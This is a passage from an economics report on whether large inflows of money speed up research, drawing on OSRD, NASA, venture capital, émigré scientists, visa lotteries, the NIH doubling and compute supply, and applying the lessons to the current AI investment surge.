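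The two economists compared the wording of these reports with US patents from before 1958, the year NASA was created, to identify which industries in which counties were already working on space technology. They then used a triple difference, comparing places with more and less of this early experience, before and after the space race began, in the two main space industries (transport equipment and electronics) and in other industries. The data cover 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

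The space industries in experienced counties grew by 35–50% in employment, output and capital. Their productivity did not rise noticeably, and the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Florida State University (2026) reports that each dollar of space spending raised local output by about $0.30, compared with $0.60–0.80 for general government spending.

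That last figure, known as the fiscal multiplier, is much less certain than the others. It was 1.6 in the 2023 draft, about the same as for other government spending, but less than a fifth of that in the published version. Gross and Sampat's wartime article cites an even earlier version as evidence of a large multiplier. The finding of little or no gain in productivity appears in both the 2023 draft and the published version, so it deserves more weight.

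None of these results measures how much the money sped up space technology. The United States was nowhere near able to land people on the Moon when President Kennedy set that goal in 1961, and it did so eight years later. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor described the programme as an engineering feat that combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". A surge of money can bring a milestone forward by years without doing much for the rest of the economy.

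Kantor and Whalley may also have missed some spillovers, because they looked only at manufacturing and studied NASA's contractors but not its own research centres or its spending at universities. *Space exploration and economic growth* reports a much larger effect. In its model of the whole economy, space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised real GDP by 2.2% on average after 20 years. Such a model can include benefits anywhere in the country, but its results depend more on assumptions about how the economy works.

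### Why the results differ

Some of the contrast between OSRD and NASA comes from what the economists measured. Gross and Sampat counted patents, jobs and firms, and had no data on productivity. OSRD's clusters may have produced more inventions and employed more people without getting more output from each worker and machine, as happened with NASA's contractors. Even so, the wartime clusters attracted firms that had never worked for OSRD, while the space-related growth stayed in the industries that received the money.

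The kind of research is a likely reason for the difference. OSRD advanced technologies such as radar and electronics, which had barely existed before the war and had many civilian uses after it, while NASA mostly combined existing technologies into specialised products such as space capsules. OSRD's biggest laboratories were at universities, whereas universities accounted for only 1.7% of the people working for NASA and its contractors in 1965. Lack of time is a less likely reason, because Kantor and Whalley's data run for 23 years after the Moon landing, and the effects in the late 1980s were not much larger than in the 1960s.

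Studies of defence research have found more spillovers than Kantor and Whalley did. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, used data on industries in many rich countries and on French firms. They reasoned that military budgets respond mainly to wars and foreign threats, so they used predicted changes in defence research to get round the selection problem. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own by 5–6%. Companies in the same industry in other countries also did more research, and the additional private research raised productivity.

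These results conflict with the space study's findings on productivity, but they cover many countries and programmes, while the space study covers one. Clancy points out that findings from a single programme may not represent public research in general, and the space race may be an unusual case because it had one goal and few customers. The defence study compares industries, so it can't show whether companies hired their extra researchers away from other industries.

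### Following the national budget

Economists can compare the whole country with itself over time to avoid counting relocated activity as new activity. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five large US agencies. They were looking for changes that were not a response to the state of the economy. If Congress raises research spending because the economy is booming, the boom will look like a result of the research.

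They then estimated how productivity developed after each change, using what economists call local projections. In simplified form,

productivity h years later − productivity just before = βₕ × budget change + other factors + error

They estimate this separately for each horizon h. The coefficient may be near zero after two years and positive after ten, as one would expect if research takes a long time to raise productivity. The outcome is productivity across American business, so it includes spillovers between regions and industries. A researcher's move from Ohio to California affects the estimate only if it changes the national total.

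More money for non-defence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher productivity. The December 2025 version puts the return at 140–210%. Roughly speaking, an additional dollar of government research capital, meaning the accumulated value of past research, raises business output by $1.40–2.10 a year. To get from percentages to dollars, economists multiply the elasticity of output to research capital by the ratio of output to that capital. If a 1% increase in the capital raised output by 0.1%, and output were 20 times the capital, the return would be 0.1 × 20 = 2, or 200%. (These are invented numbers.)

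This method is imprecise because oil crises, wars and computers also affected productivity over the same 70 years. If an effect takes 15 years to appear, those years contain fewer than five separate periods in which to observe it. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* estimated a return of 150–300%, and the top of the range has since fallen by nearly a third. Even the lowest estimate is very high for an investment, but the method is better at showing that public research is worth the money than at measuring the return.

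NASA's research counts as non-defence, but NASA is only one of the five agencies, so a high average return doesn't contradict Kantor and Whalley. Health and basic science could have done much better than space, or NASA's benefits could have appeared outside manufacturing. The findings on defence research are harder to reconcile. According to ITIF (2024), a technology policy institute, Fieldhouse and Mertens found no significant effect of defence research on productivity and suggest that military inventions are often slow to reach the public. Moretti and his colleagues did find productivity gains. The two results can both be right if defence research helps the companies close to it but its national effect is too small or too slow to detect.

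### When private investors rush in

Governments paid for all the surges described so far, whereas most of the money entering AI comes from companies and investors seeking a profit. The nearest precedents are booms in venture capital. In 1979 the US Department of Labor relaxed its interpretation of a rule requiring pension funds to invest prudently, which freed them to put money into venture capital. *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) used this change to study venture capital's effect on patenting in 20 manufacturing industries.

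They reasoned that the new money would mostly go to industries that already attracted venture capital, so patents should have risen most there. They estimated that venture capital accounted for about 8% of industrial innovations between 1983 and 1992, although it amounted to less than 3% of what companies spent on research. By that estimate, a dollar of venture capital produced almost three times as many patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research.

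There are two reasons for caution. The industries that venture capitalists already liked may have been about to take off in the 1980s anyway, which would bring the selection problem back. Start-ups may also patent more readily than large companies, perhaps to impress investors. Kortum and Lerner checked this second possibility with companies in Middlesex County and found that patents owned by venture-backed companies received more citations, so these companies were probably not just patenting trivial ideas.

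An investment boom might also change which projects get funded. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared start-ups that received their first venture capital when investors were funding many companies with those that received it in quieter times. Start-ups first funded in the busy periods were less likely to reach the stock market, but those that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and more citations to those patents. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that plentiful money leads investors to try riskier and more original ideas.

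The patent comparison covers only companies that reached the stock market, so it doesn't show that a boom produces more total innovation per dollar. Suppose 20 of 100 start-ups from a quiet market go public with 10 patents each, and 14 of 100 from a hot market go public with 14 each. The hot market's successful companies have 40% more patents each, but they hold 196 in total, compared with 200 for the quiet market's. An AI boom could likewise produce more failures and more breakthroughs than a steady flow of money, with an uncertain effect on the average.

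### Two computing programmes that fell short

Surges of money often become famous by succeeding, and economists and historians are more likely to study the famous ones. Two large programmes of the 1980s help correct for this bias toward successes, since both tried to speed up AI and missed their main goals.

In 1982, Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Engineers designed machines that ran many processors at once and drew conclusions from stored facts and rules. Pollack (1992), in *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation*, reported that the government had spent more than $400 million without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. By then, the government was offering the software free to anyone.

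The US military's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the extra spending at $1 billion over ten years. The agency tried to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together, and to demonstrate them in applications such as a self-driving vehicle. The programme produced useful advances in computing but never achieved machine intelligence. It lost much of its momentum in the late 1980s, when money for AI became scarce.

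These failures are a reason not to assume that progress toward a goal is proportional to spending. Both programmes depended on computers that were far too slow by later standards, and money spent on reasoning software could do little about that. The programmes may still have had an effect, but neither has a good comparison group, and nobody has established how Japanese or American AI would have developed without them. Both also trained researchers, whose later work wouldn't be included in a count of finished machines.

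The bias towards successes is also smaller in some studies than in others. Gross and Sampat chose a celebrated programme, OSRD, but they included all its contracts, even for failures such as an attempt to make synthetic penicillin. Kantor and Whalley chose an even more celebrated programme and found disappointing economic effects. Fieldhouse and Mertens's study is the least biased in this way, because it includes every significant budget change, whether or not anything famous came of it.

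### How closely these cases resemble AI

The AI surge is larger than any of these. NASA received a little over 0.7% of US GDP in the mid-1960s, while the June forecast for five technology firms' capital spending in 2026 equals 2.4% of GDP. OSRD's total spending was less than these firms are forecast to spend in a week. The difference in research spending is smaller than these figures suggest, because much of the firms' spending is not for research.

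| Case | Closest to the AI surge in | Furthest from it in |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime research | Very fast growth and a shortage of experts | Military choice of projects |
| Space race | Heavy spending on engineering and equipment | One customer and one fixed goal |
| Defence research | Effects on companies' own research | Public money and secrecy |
| Changes in US research budgets | Effects across the whole economy | Mostly modest changes in public money |
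| Venture capital booms | Private investors in search of profit | Many small firms instead of a few giants |
| 1980s computing programmes | The technology itself | Much smaller budgets and slower computers |

The venture capital studies cover investments whose motives most resemble those behind AI spending, but they are also the most exposed to the selection problem. The wartime study handles that problem better, but OSRD entered areas where the federal government had funded almost no research, so its early spending may have gone to easy discoveries. AI was already a well-funded industry in 2022, and if returns diminish, each additional dollar should achieve less. Gross and Sampat also caution that the American research system is far more developed today than it was in 1940.

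OSRD officials found good researchers harder to get than money. The same may be true of AI companies, which can order chips much faster than anyone can train experienced scientists.

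## What happens when researchers arrive, leave or die

To gain experienced researchers quickly, a field has to attract them from elsewhere. Economists have studied what happens when scientists move suddenly, mostly because of dictators, wars or visa rules. American inventors patented more in the areas of chemistry that German Jewish refugees joined. When Soviet mathematicians arrived sixty years later, they published a great deal, but the Americans working on the most similar topics published less.

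### Moves that had nothing to do with the field

Researchers tend to move into fields that are doing well, which brings back the selection problem. Their moves work as a natural experiment only if neither the timing nor the direction depends on the prospects of the field they join.

The Nazi government's dismissals meet the condition on timing, because their date didn't depend on the prospects of American chemistry. On 7 April 1933, 67 days after taking power, the government ordered the removal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. The condition on direction is harder to meet, because a dismissed chemist could still choose a country and a topic with good prospects.

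The collapse of the Soviet Union comes closer to meeting both conditions. The Soviet state had kept its mathematicians apart from Western colleagues for decades, and the two groups had specialised in different topics. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the state to fall, so Americans had not picked their topics with Soviet competition in mind. The Soviet mathematicians who then arrived entered some fields of American mathematics in large numbers and others hardly at all.

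Neither case involved typical researchers. The Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States had published an average of 18 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8 for those who stayed.

### Chemists who attracted newcomers

*German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) starts from a list of all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. Of these, 93 lost their posts and 26 went on to work in the United States. The 535 chemists' American patents fell into 166 classes of invention. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these classes, and the other 106 served as a comparison group. The economists counted American inventors' patents in each class, excluding the émigrés' own.

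| Patents by American inventors, per class and year | 1920–32 | 1933–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Classes with patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives 107.8 extra patents per class per year. The estimate falls to 75.4, or 31% of the comparison group's average, after allowing for foreign patenting, the age of each class and patent-sharing agreements between firms.

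To deal with the émigrés' choice of topic, Moser and colleagues used as an instrument the classes in which any dismissed chemist had patented before 1933, wherever that chemist later went. The chemists had chosen those topics in Germany, with no reason to consider American prospects. Using the instrument raised the estimate to 71%, likely because anti-Semitism kept many émigrés out of the most promising areas. The chemical company DuPont, for instance, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

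The 71% estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about 23% to 118%, which overlaps the simpler estimate's range of 16% to 47%, so the two don't clearly disagree. When the economists also allowed each class to continue on its own pre-1933 trend, the estimated effect of the dismissed chemists' fields shrank, and they concede that their main figures may be too high.

The growth came from newcomers, while Americans who already worked in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. Each émigré class attracted 58 more new inventors a year, an increase of 35%, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards. The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

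The estimate is a poor guide to the value of one additional chemist. An extra 75 patents in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 for each of the 26 professors, though some patents may be counted in two classes. That is too many to attribute to the professors alone. Moser and colleagues think the professors' fields indicate where a much larger group of refugees worked, including 34 younger chemists whom they also traced. Some of the growth may also have had other causes.

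### Mathematicians who took other people's places

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans who had worked on Soviet-style topics with Americans who had not. For each mathematician they measured how closely his or her papers before 1990 matched the Soviet mix of 63 fields. In simplified form, they then estimated

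papers in a year = personal effect + year effect + career stage + θ × (overlap with Soviet fields, from 1992 on) + error

A negative θ means that the Americans most exposed to the newcomers fell behind the rest. With overlap measured as a correlation, θ was −0.13. Over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, a mathematician whose work matched the Soviet mix perfectly would therefore have published 2.2 fewer papers than one whose work was unrelated to it. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American published in those years. Perfect overlap is an extreme case, since the highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63.

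Young mathematicians suffered most. More of them stopped publishing, and those at universities that hired émigrés were more likely to move. The most exposed Americans wrote 15–20% fewer highly cited papers, unless they coauthored papers with an émigré.

To find the effect on the total, Borjas and Doran used each American's career before 1992 to predict later output.

| Papers a year, 1992–99 | Predicted | Actual |
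|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The shortfall of 236 papers is small enough to be chance. A second method, covering the years to 2008, gave a total 284 papers a year above the prediction, also within the margin of error. The United States had gained 336 mathematicians who each published four times as much as the average American mathematician, but the number of papers hardly changed.

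### Why chemistry grew and mathematics did not

The Soviet mathematicians brought plenty of new ideas, so a lack of them can't explain the difference. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor could help him. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled.

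A shortage of jobs is a better explanation. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time posts in American mathematics departments that award doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the strongest departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American departments, and all refused. Émigré chemists also struggled to find work in the 1930s, but inventors could work in industry as well as at universities, and the patent office sets no limit on the number of patents.

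Journals, by contrast, have limited space. Borjas and Doran compared the ten countries with the most mathematicians and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled. Losses also tended to be larger where mathematicians published in the same journals as foreigners, so competition for space, as well as for jobs, seems to have mattered. This weakens the finding about the total, because if journals print a fixed number of papers, the count will stay flat however much mathematicians learn from one another. Total citations were about 4% above the prediction, but that too could be chance. The study is therefore better evidence that the newcomers displaced Americans than that mathematics failed to advance.

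The two studies also count different people. New entrants produced the growth in chemistry, while Borjas and Doran's totals include only émigrés and Americans who had published by 1989. Those totals would leave out any influx of new American mathematicians, but there probably wasn't one, since unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. Students with Soviet supervisors published more, but they were only 3% of students, and those whose American supervisors worked on Soviet-style topics published less.

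The studies largely agree about researchers already in the field, since neither found that these researchers gained from the arrivals. The studies differed in whether the field had room for more people.

### One employer or a whole city

The H-1B visa is the main way for American employers to hire skilled foreigners temporarily. Congress has varied the annual cap on these visas between 65,000 and 195,000. *The Supply Side of Innovation* (Kerr and Lincoln, 2010) used these changes to compare cities and firms that relied heavily on the visas with others that did not. When admissions rose, the dependent cities and firms employed more immigrant scientists and engineers, and inventors with Indian and Chinese names patented more. The effects on native-born workers were small, and the results ruled out displacement. Total invention rose mainly because of the immigrants' own work.

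The selection problem could bias this comparison. If Congress raised the cap because technology companies were booming, the cities where those companies were based would have grown anyway.

Lotteries avoid this difficulty because chance alone decides which firms win a visa. Doran, Gelber and Isen matched lottery results to tax records and patents in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022). Each additional visa crowded out about 1.5 other workers at the winning firm and had at most a modest effect on its innovation. They concluded that firms with H-1B workers grow faster and innovate more because of other differences between them and firms without such workers. However, evidence from the 2007 lottery shows no net displacement of native-born graduates at the winning firms, so the crowding out is less certain than the lottery design suggests.

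A city can gain a good deal from a visa even when the firm that wins it gains nothing. Suppose a firm wins 10 visas and, at Doran and colleagues' ratio, employs 15 fewer other people. It has 5 fewer staff and no more patents than before. If 12 of the 15 find similar jobs elsewhere in the city, the city has 7 more skilled workers than it would have had. Comparing firms that won the lottery with firms that lost would understate the gain if some of the 12 joined losing firms, because those hires would improve the losers' results relative to the winner's.

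The benefits might also go to firms that were never in the lottery. In the economic model of *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* (2024), easing the visa limits raises average productivity mainly because more young firms start up and survive, while older and less productive ones close. This is only a model, but a comparison of existing firms would miss such an effect.

These explanations don't fully reconcile the two studies, because Kerr and Lincoln found gains in dependent firms as well as in cities. The lottery provides more trustworthy evidence for a single firm. There is no similar lottery between cities, so the gain to cities is plausible but less well established.

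### Losing people and losing equipment

The Nazis dismissed far more scientists from some German departments than from others, and Allied bombs later destroyed some departments' buildings and spared others. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used both events to compare the effects of losing people and losing facilities. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its facilities reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations. If output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and the loss of facilities would move it to about the 48th. Departments eventually recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still reduced output in the long run.

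Moser and colleagues, summarising Waldinger's other work, report that the departments' lasting decline came from hiring weaker replacements. The scientists who remained were about as productive as before, though doctoral students suffered from losing their supervisors.

The results don't show that people are always four times as important as equipment, since replacing 10% of the scientists may cost much more or less than replacing 10% of the buildings. Many sciences also depend more on expensive machines today than in the 1940s. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* examines fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists recovered quickly from losing generic equipment, but losing specialised equipment and material they had built up for their own research reduced their output for a long time.

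A scientist's early death is another useful natural experiment, because its timing is rarely related to the state of the field. Borjas and Doran report that Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found that the co-authors of leading scientists became much less productive after the leading scientist died. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked beyond the co-authors and found that outsiders entered the fields of leading life scientists who had died. A study of co-authors alone would miss the outsiders' work and overstate the loss to the field.

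### A field's gain and the world's gain

Outsiders who enter a field stop doing something else, and people who lose their positions in it usually find other work. So the gain to a field can differ greatly from the gain to the world.

Take a hypothetical field in which each researcher produces 1 unit of useful work a year. One hundred people arrive and displace 40 incumbents, who find less productive jobs elsewhere and now produce 0.5 units each. The field gains 100 units from the arrivals and loses 40 from the incumbents:

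gain to the field = 100 − 40 = 60 units a year

The world still has the displaced incumbents' new work, so it loses only 40 × 0.5 = 20 units from their move. But it also loses whatever the arrivals were producing before. If that was 0.6 units each, then

gain to the world = 100 × (1 − 0.6) − 40 × (1 − 0.5) = 40 − 20 = 20 units a year

The answer depends heavily on what the arrivals would otherwise have done.

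| Each arrival's output in the old job | Gain to the field | Gain to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (barred from research) | 60 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 60 | −10 |

The top row resembles the case of the dismissed chemists, since Germany had stopped them from working at its universities. In that row, the world gains more than the field does. In the bottom row, the field grows by 60 units but the world is worse off, because the arrivals were almost as useful where they were before. All three rows ignore spillovers, such as the new inventors whom the chemists attracted.

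The field's gain from a researcher's move is the right figure for estimating how much sooner a technology arrives. Whether the move was worthwhile depends instead on the world's gain, assuming a unit of work is equally valuable in every field.

### What this means for hiring in AI

AI companies hire thousands of people because they expect AI to improve, so their hiring is not a natural experiment. We can't estimate the effect of this hiring from the émigré and visa studies, but they suggest what its size depends on.

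How much hiring adds to the field of AI depends partly on where the recruits come from. A company's headcount rises by one whether it hires a physicist who is switching to AI or a researcher from another AI laboratory, but only the physicist adds to the field.

The effect of new recruits also depends on whether the companies have room for them. The companies' budgets are growing fast, so they can create new posts, which American mathematics departments could not do in the 1990s. But compute could become scarce, as journal space was then. If a company has a fixed number of chips this year, a new researcher's experiments may displace a colleague's, even if their work doesn't overlap.

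The slow growth in American chemistry is a poor guide to the next few years of AI, because it came largely from people whom the émigrés drew into their fields and peaked more than 20 years after the dismissals. Patents also publish the details of an invention, whereas an AI company that keeps its methods secret gives outsiders less to build on. Over a few years, then, most of the benefit of hiring would probably come from the recruits' own work.

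The Soviet émigrés amounted to about 1% of the existing number of American mathematicians, so their effect may also differ from that of a much larger inflow. A larger inflow might exhaust the supply of excellent recruits or, by making the field more attractive, bring in people who would not otherwise have considered it.

The German dismissals suggest that losing a tenth of its researchers would hurt an AI company more than losing a tenth of its chips, since chips are more like generic equipment than like instruments that scientists build for themselves. But the German departments declined because they could not find equally good replacements. A rich company may be able to hire replacements from a competitor, which would then bear much of the loss.

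## How much of the money becomes additional research

Additionality, the share of an inflow that becomes extra research input, depends largely on how easily the supply of researchers and equipment can grow. It also depends on whether the money replaces other people's spending or attracts more of it.

### Dividing the money between quantity and price

Supply elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1%. If 1% higher pay brings 0.5% more researchers into a field, e is 0.5. Spending is price times quantity, so a 1% rise in price goes with a rise of about (1 + e)% in spending, of which e% is extra quantity. For larger changes, economists use logarithms:

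log rise in research input = e/(1 + e) × log rise in spending

log rise in price = 1/(1 + e) × log rise in spending

With e = 0.5, one-third of the log rise in spending goes into the quantity of research and two-thirds into its price. Doubling spending therefore multiplies research input by the cube root of 2, or 1.26, so the field gets 26% more research and pays 59% more for each unit. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on e.

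| Supply elasticity | Extra input if spending doubles | Price rise if spending doubles | Extra input if spending rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 71% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 124% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 192% |
| 5 | 78% | 12% | 282% |
| No limit on supply | 100% | 0% | 400% |

If a field spends $100 million a year and receives another $100 million, with e = 0.5, about $59 million of the new money goes to existing researchers, who do the same work for higher pay. The other $41 million hires new people, who would have cost $26 million at the old rates, so additionality is 26%. If spending rises fivefold instead, the extra $400 million buys research that would have cost $71 million at the old rates. Additionality falls to 18% because each addition to the field costs more than the last.

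### Scientists' pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, so extra money will buy little additional research if the number of scientists grows slowly. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used a US household survey and found that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30–50% too high, because they count higher pay as more research. If an estimate is 50% too high, the true increase in research is two-thirds of the estimated increase.

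Tax breaks for research can also raise researchers' pay. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of the cost of employing research workers. When the share of pay it covered rose by 1%, pay rose by 0.2% in the short run and 0.24% in the long run. If a temporary shortage of researchers were the only cause, the effect should have faded as more people trained. It may have lasted because workers bargained for a share of the tax break, or because the eight years of data were too few to show growth in the supply of researchers.

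### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

NIH funding rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the real increase at 76% when adjusted for consumer prices and 66% when adjusted for biomedical research prices. Research prices therefore rose only about 6% more than consumer prices. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, a 76% rise in spending would have pushed research prices up by 46%.

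So the supply of biomedical research seems to have been far more elastic than in the illustration. But the NIH is only one of the field's funders, so total spending probably rose by a smaller percentage than the NIH's budget. A price index can also miss some increases in the cost of research, such as those from promoting people sooner.

The number of researchers grew much less than the money. During the doubling, the number of postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates) in biology rose by 18%, and senior life scientists at universities by 13%. Between 1997 and 2003, the NIH increased the number of new standard grants by 30% and their average size by 59%. Larger grants can pay for more staff and better equipment, but Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) found in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* that, among researchers in Québec,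 the number of papers rose less than proportionally with funding.

Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates outside the United States. American laboratories could expand quickly partly because other countries had already paid to train the people they hired.

The NIH's budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its real value by 6.6% from its 2004 level. The boom had left more researchers competing for grants, and the success rate for new proposals fell from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006. Researchers applied more often as a result, which left them less time for research and for reviewing one another's proposals. The NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their lead scientists.

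Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling had increased scientific output. The number of American biomedical papers kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. They caution that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the money, or whether the papers got better. They think a slower increase in funding would have achieved more.

### Why supply responds more over ten years

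Freeman and Van Reenen explain the cost of speed with a model that economists first used for investment in machinery:

researchers this year = new recruits + (1 − share who leave) × researchers last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 in five years by growing by 100 a year, it must recruit 150 people in the first year and 170 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 75 a year. Universities that expanded to train 170 people a year would then produce more than twice as many as the field could take. If the field spreads the growth over ten years, recruitment peaks at about 122 a year.

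Growing fast is also disruptive, because experienced researchers have to train newcomers and set up laboratories instead of doing research. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of researchers added each year, adding 50 a year for ten years causes half as much total disruption as adding 100 a year for five.

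Within a year, a field can only recruit people who are already qualified, or persuade its own researchers to work longer hours or retire later. Over ten years, higher pay can influence what students study, and universities can hire more people to teach them. If e were 0.2 over one year and 2 over ten (both values are invented), doubling the spending would buy 12% more research after one year and 59% more after ten.

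Someone who starts a doctorate during a funding boom may finish in a slump, as many young biologists did. If later students learn from that experience, the next boom will attract fewer of them, and more of its money will go into higher pay.

### The cost of changing subject

Funders can also try to speed up a field by attracting established scientists from other subjects. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money this takes, using NIH competitions for research on narrow topics such as brain tumours in children. The NIH set aside about $2–3 million for each competition. Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied.

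Scientists cared much more about how close the topic was to their past work than about the money. A topic one standard deviation further from that work needed four times the expected funding to be equally attractive. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys would be a close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, though the change seems small.

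Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that changing a scientist's research by 30% costs about $4 million, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. This is partly because a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, and specialised knowledge is less useful in a new subject. Grant winners shifted their research towards the chosen topic, but the shift faded after four to five years. However, the published study found that these competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

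These figures probably overstate what it costs to bring people into AI. A grant pays for research, and scientists mostly can't keep it as income, so a dollar of salary should attract them more than a dollar of grant money. AI researchers also rent or share most of their equipment, and a growing field can start by recruiting people whose skills are already close to what it needs. But the cost of each recruit will tend to rise as the field runs out of such people.

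### Replacing other money or attracting it

Public money crowds out private money if companies or charities spend less because of it, and crowds private money in if they spend more. Crowding out can happen in individual cases. The comparison of narrow winners and losers suggested that an NIH grant may partly replace money the winner could have found elsewhere. Wallsten argues in *The R&D Boondoggle* that governments should penalise, or at least not reward, officials for funding projects that companies would have carried out anyway, but that this would be difficult.

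On average, though, public funding seems to increase private spending. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviewed about 20 years of studies and concluded that both subsidies and tax breaks lead companies to invest more in research. The estimates for later results, such as productivity, are less certain. An older study, *Effects of Government R&D on Private R&D Investment and Productivity*, found that each dollar the US government spent on research contracts with industry led to about $0.27 of additional private spending. But paying contractors' overheads seemed to reduce their own spending.

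Goolsbee reached the opposite conclusion about private research. Government spending raises scientists' pay everywhere, so companies that receive no public money also have to pay more and can afford fewer scientists. The two findings can both be true because the first is about research spending, while Goolsbee's is about the amount of research done. Suppose a company employs 100 scientists at $100,000 each, and government hiring drives their pay up by 10%. If the company keeps 95 of them, its research shrinks by 5%, but its research budget rises from $10 million to $10.45 million, which would count as crowding in if a study measured only budgets.

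One investor's money can also replace or attract another's. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into an AI company that would otherwise have raised $80 million from other investors. The company has gained only $20 million. If the others put their $80 million into a rival AI company instead, the field gains $100 million, but if they buy property, the field gains only $20 million. The effect could exceed $100 million if a respected investor's decision persuades others to follow. An investor who buys existing shares from an earlier owner gives the company nothing to spend on research.

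### Chips, data centres and power stations

In their model of the AI boom, Wachter and Wachter treat each dollar of capital spending as a real quantity of equipment. They argue that general inflation of about 8–12% between 2024 and 2027 is small compared with the rise they estimate in the five largest firms' annual spending, from $226 billion to $1,090 billion. But the relevant prices are those of chips, buildings and electricity, which the surge in spending may itself push up.

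Spending of $1,090 billion would be 4.8 times the 2024 level. If the supply elasticity of this equipment were 5, the firms would get 3.7 times as much of it, and its price would be 30% higher than without the surge. With an elasticity of 2, they would get 2.9 times as much at a price 69% higher. Both elasticities are assumptions, not estimates. Chips also improve every year, so the price of a given amount of computing may keep falling during the surge, but more slowly than it otherwise would.

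Supply also takes time to grow. Using figures from mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how long an AI developer has to wait for more compute at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
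| A very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A company that suddenly spends more can get chips within months, but someone else would have bought many of them. Only the new and upgraded factories in the last two rows increase the world's supply of advanced chips. The supply of chips, like the supply of scientists, therefore responds much more over five years than over one.

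Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. On that trend it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer waits would delay this until about 2035. Epoch AI admits that the delay could be smaller and that there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save. The developer xAI built a data centre with over 100,000 chips in 122 days, when a year or two is typical. If a company pays extra for such speed, part of its money goes toward getting compute sooner instead of getting more of it.

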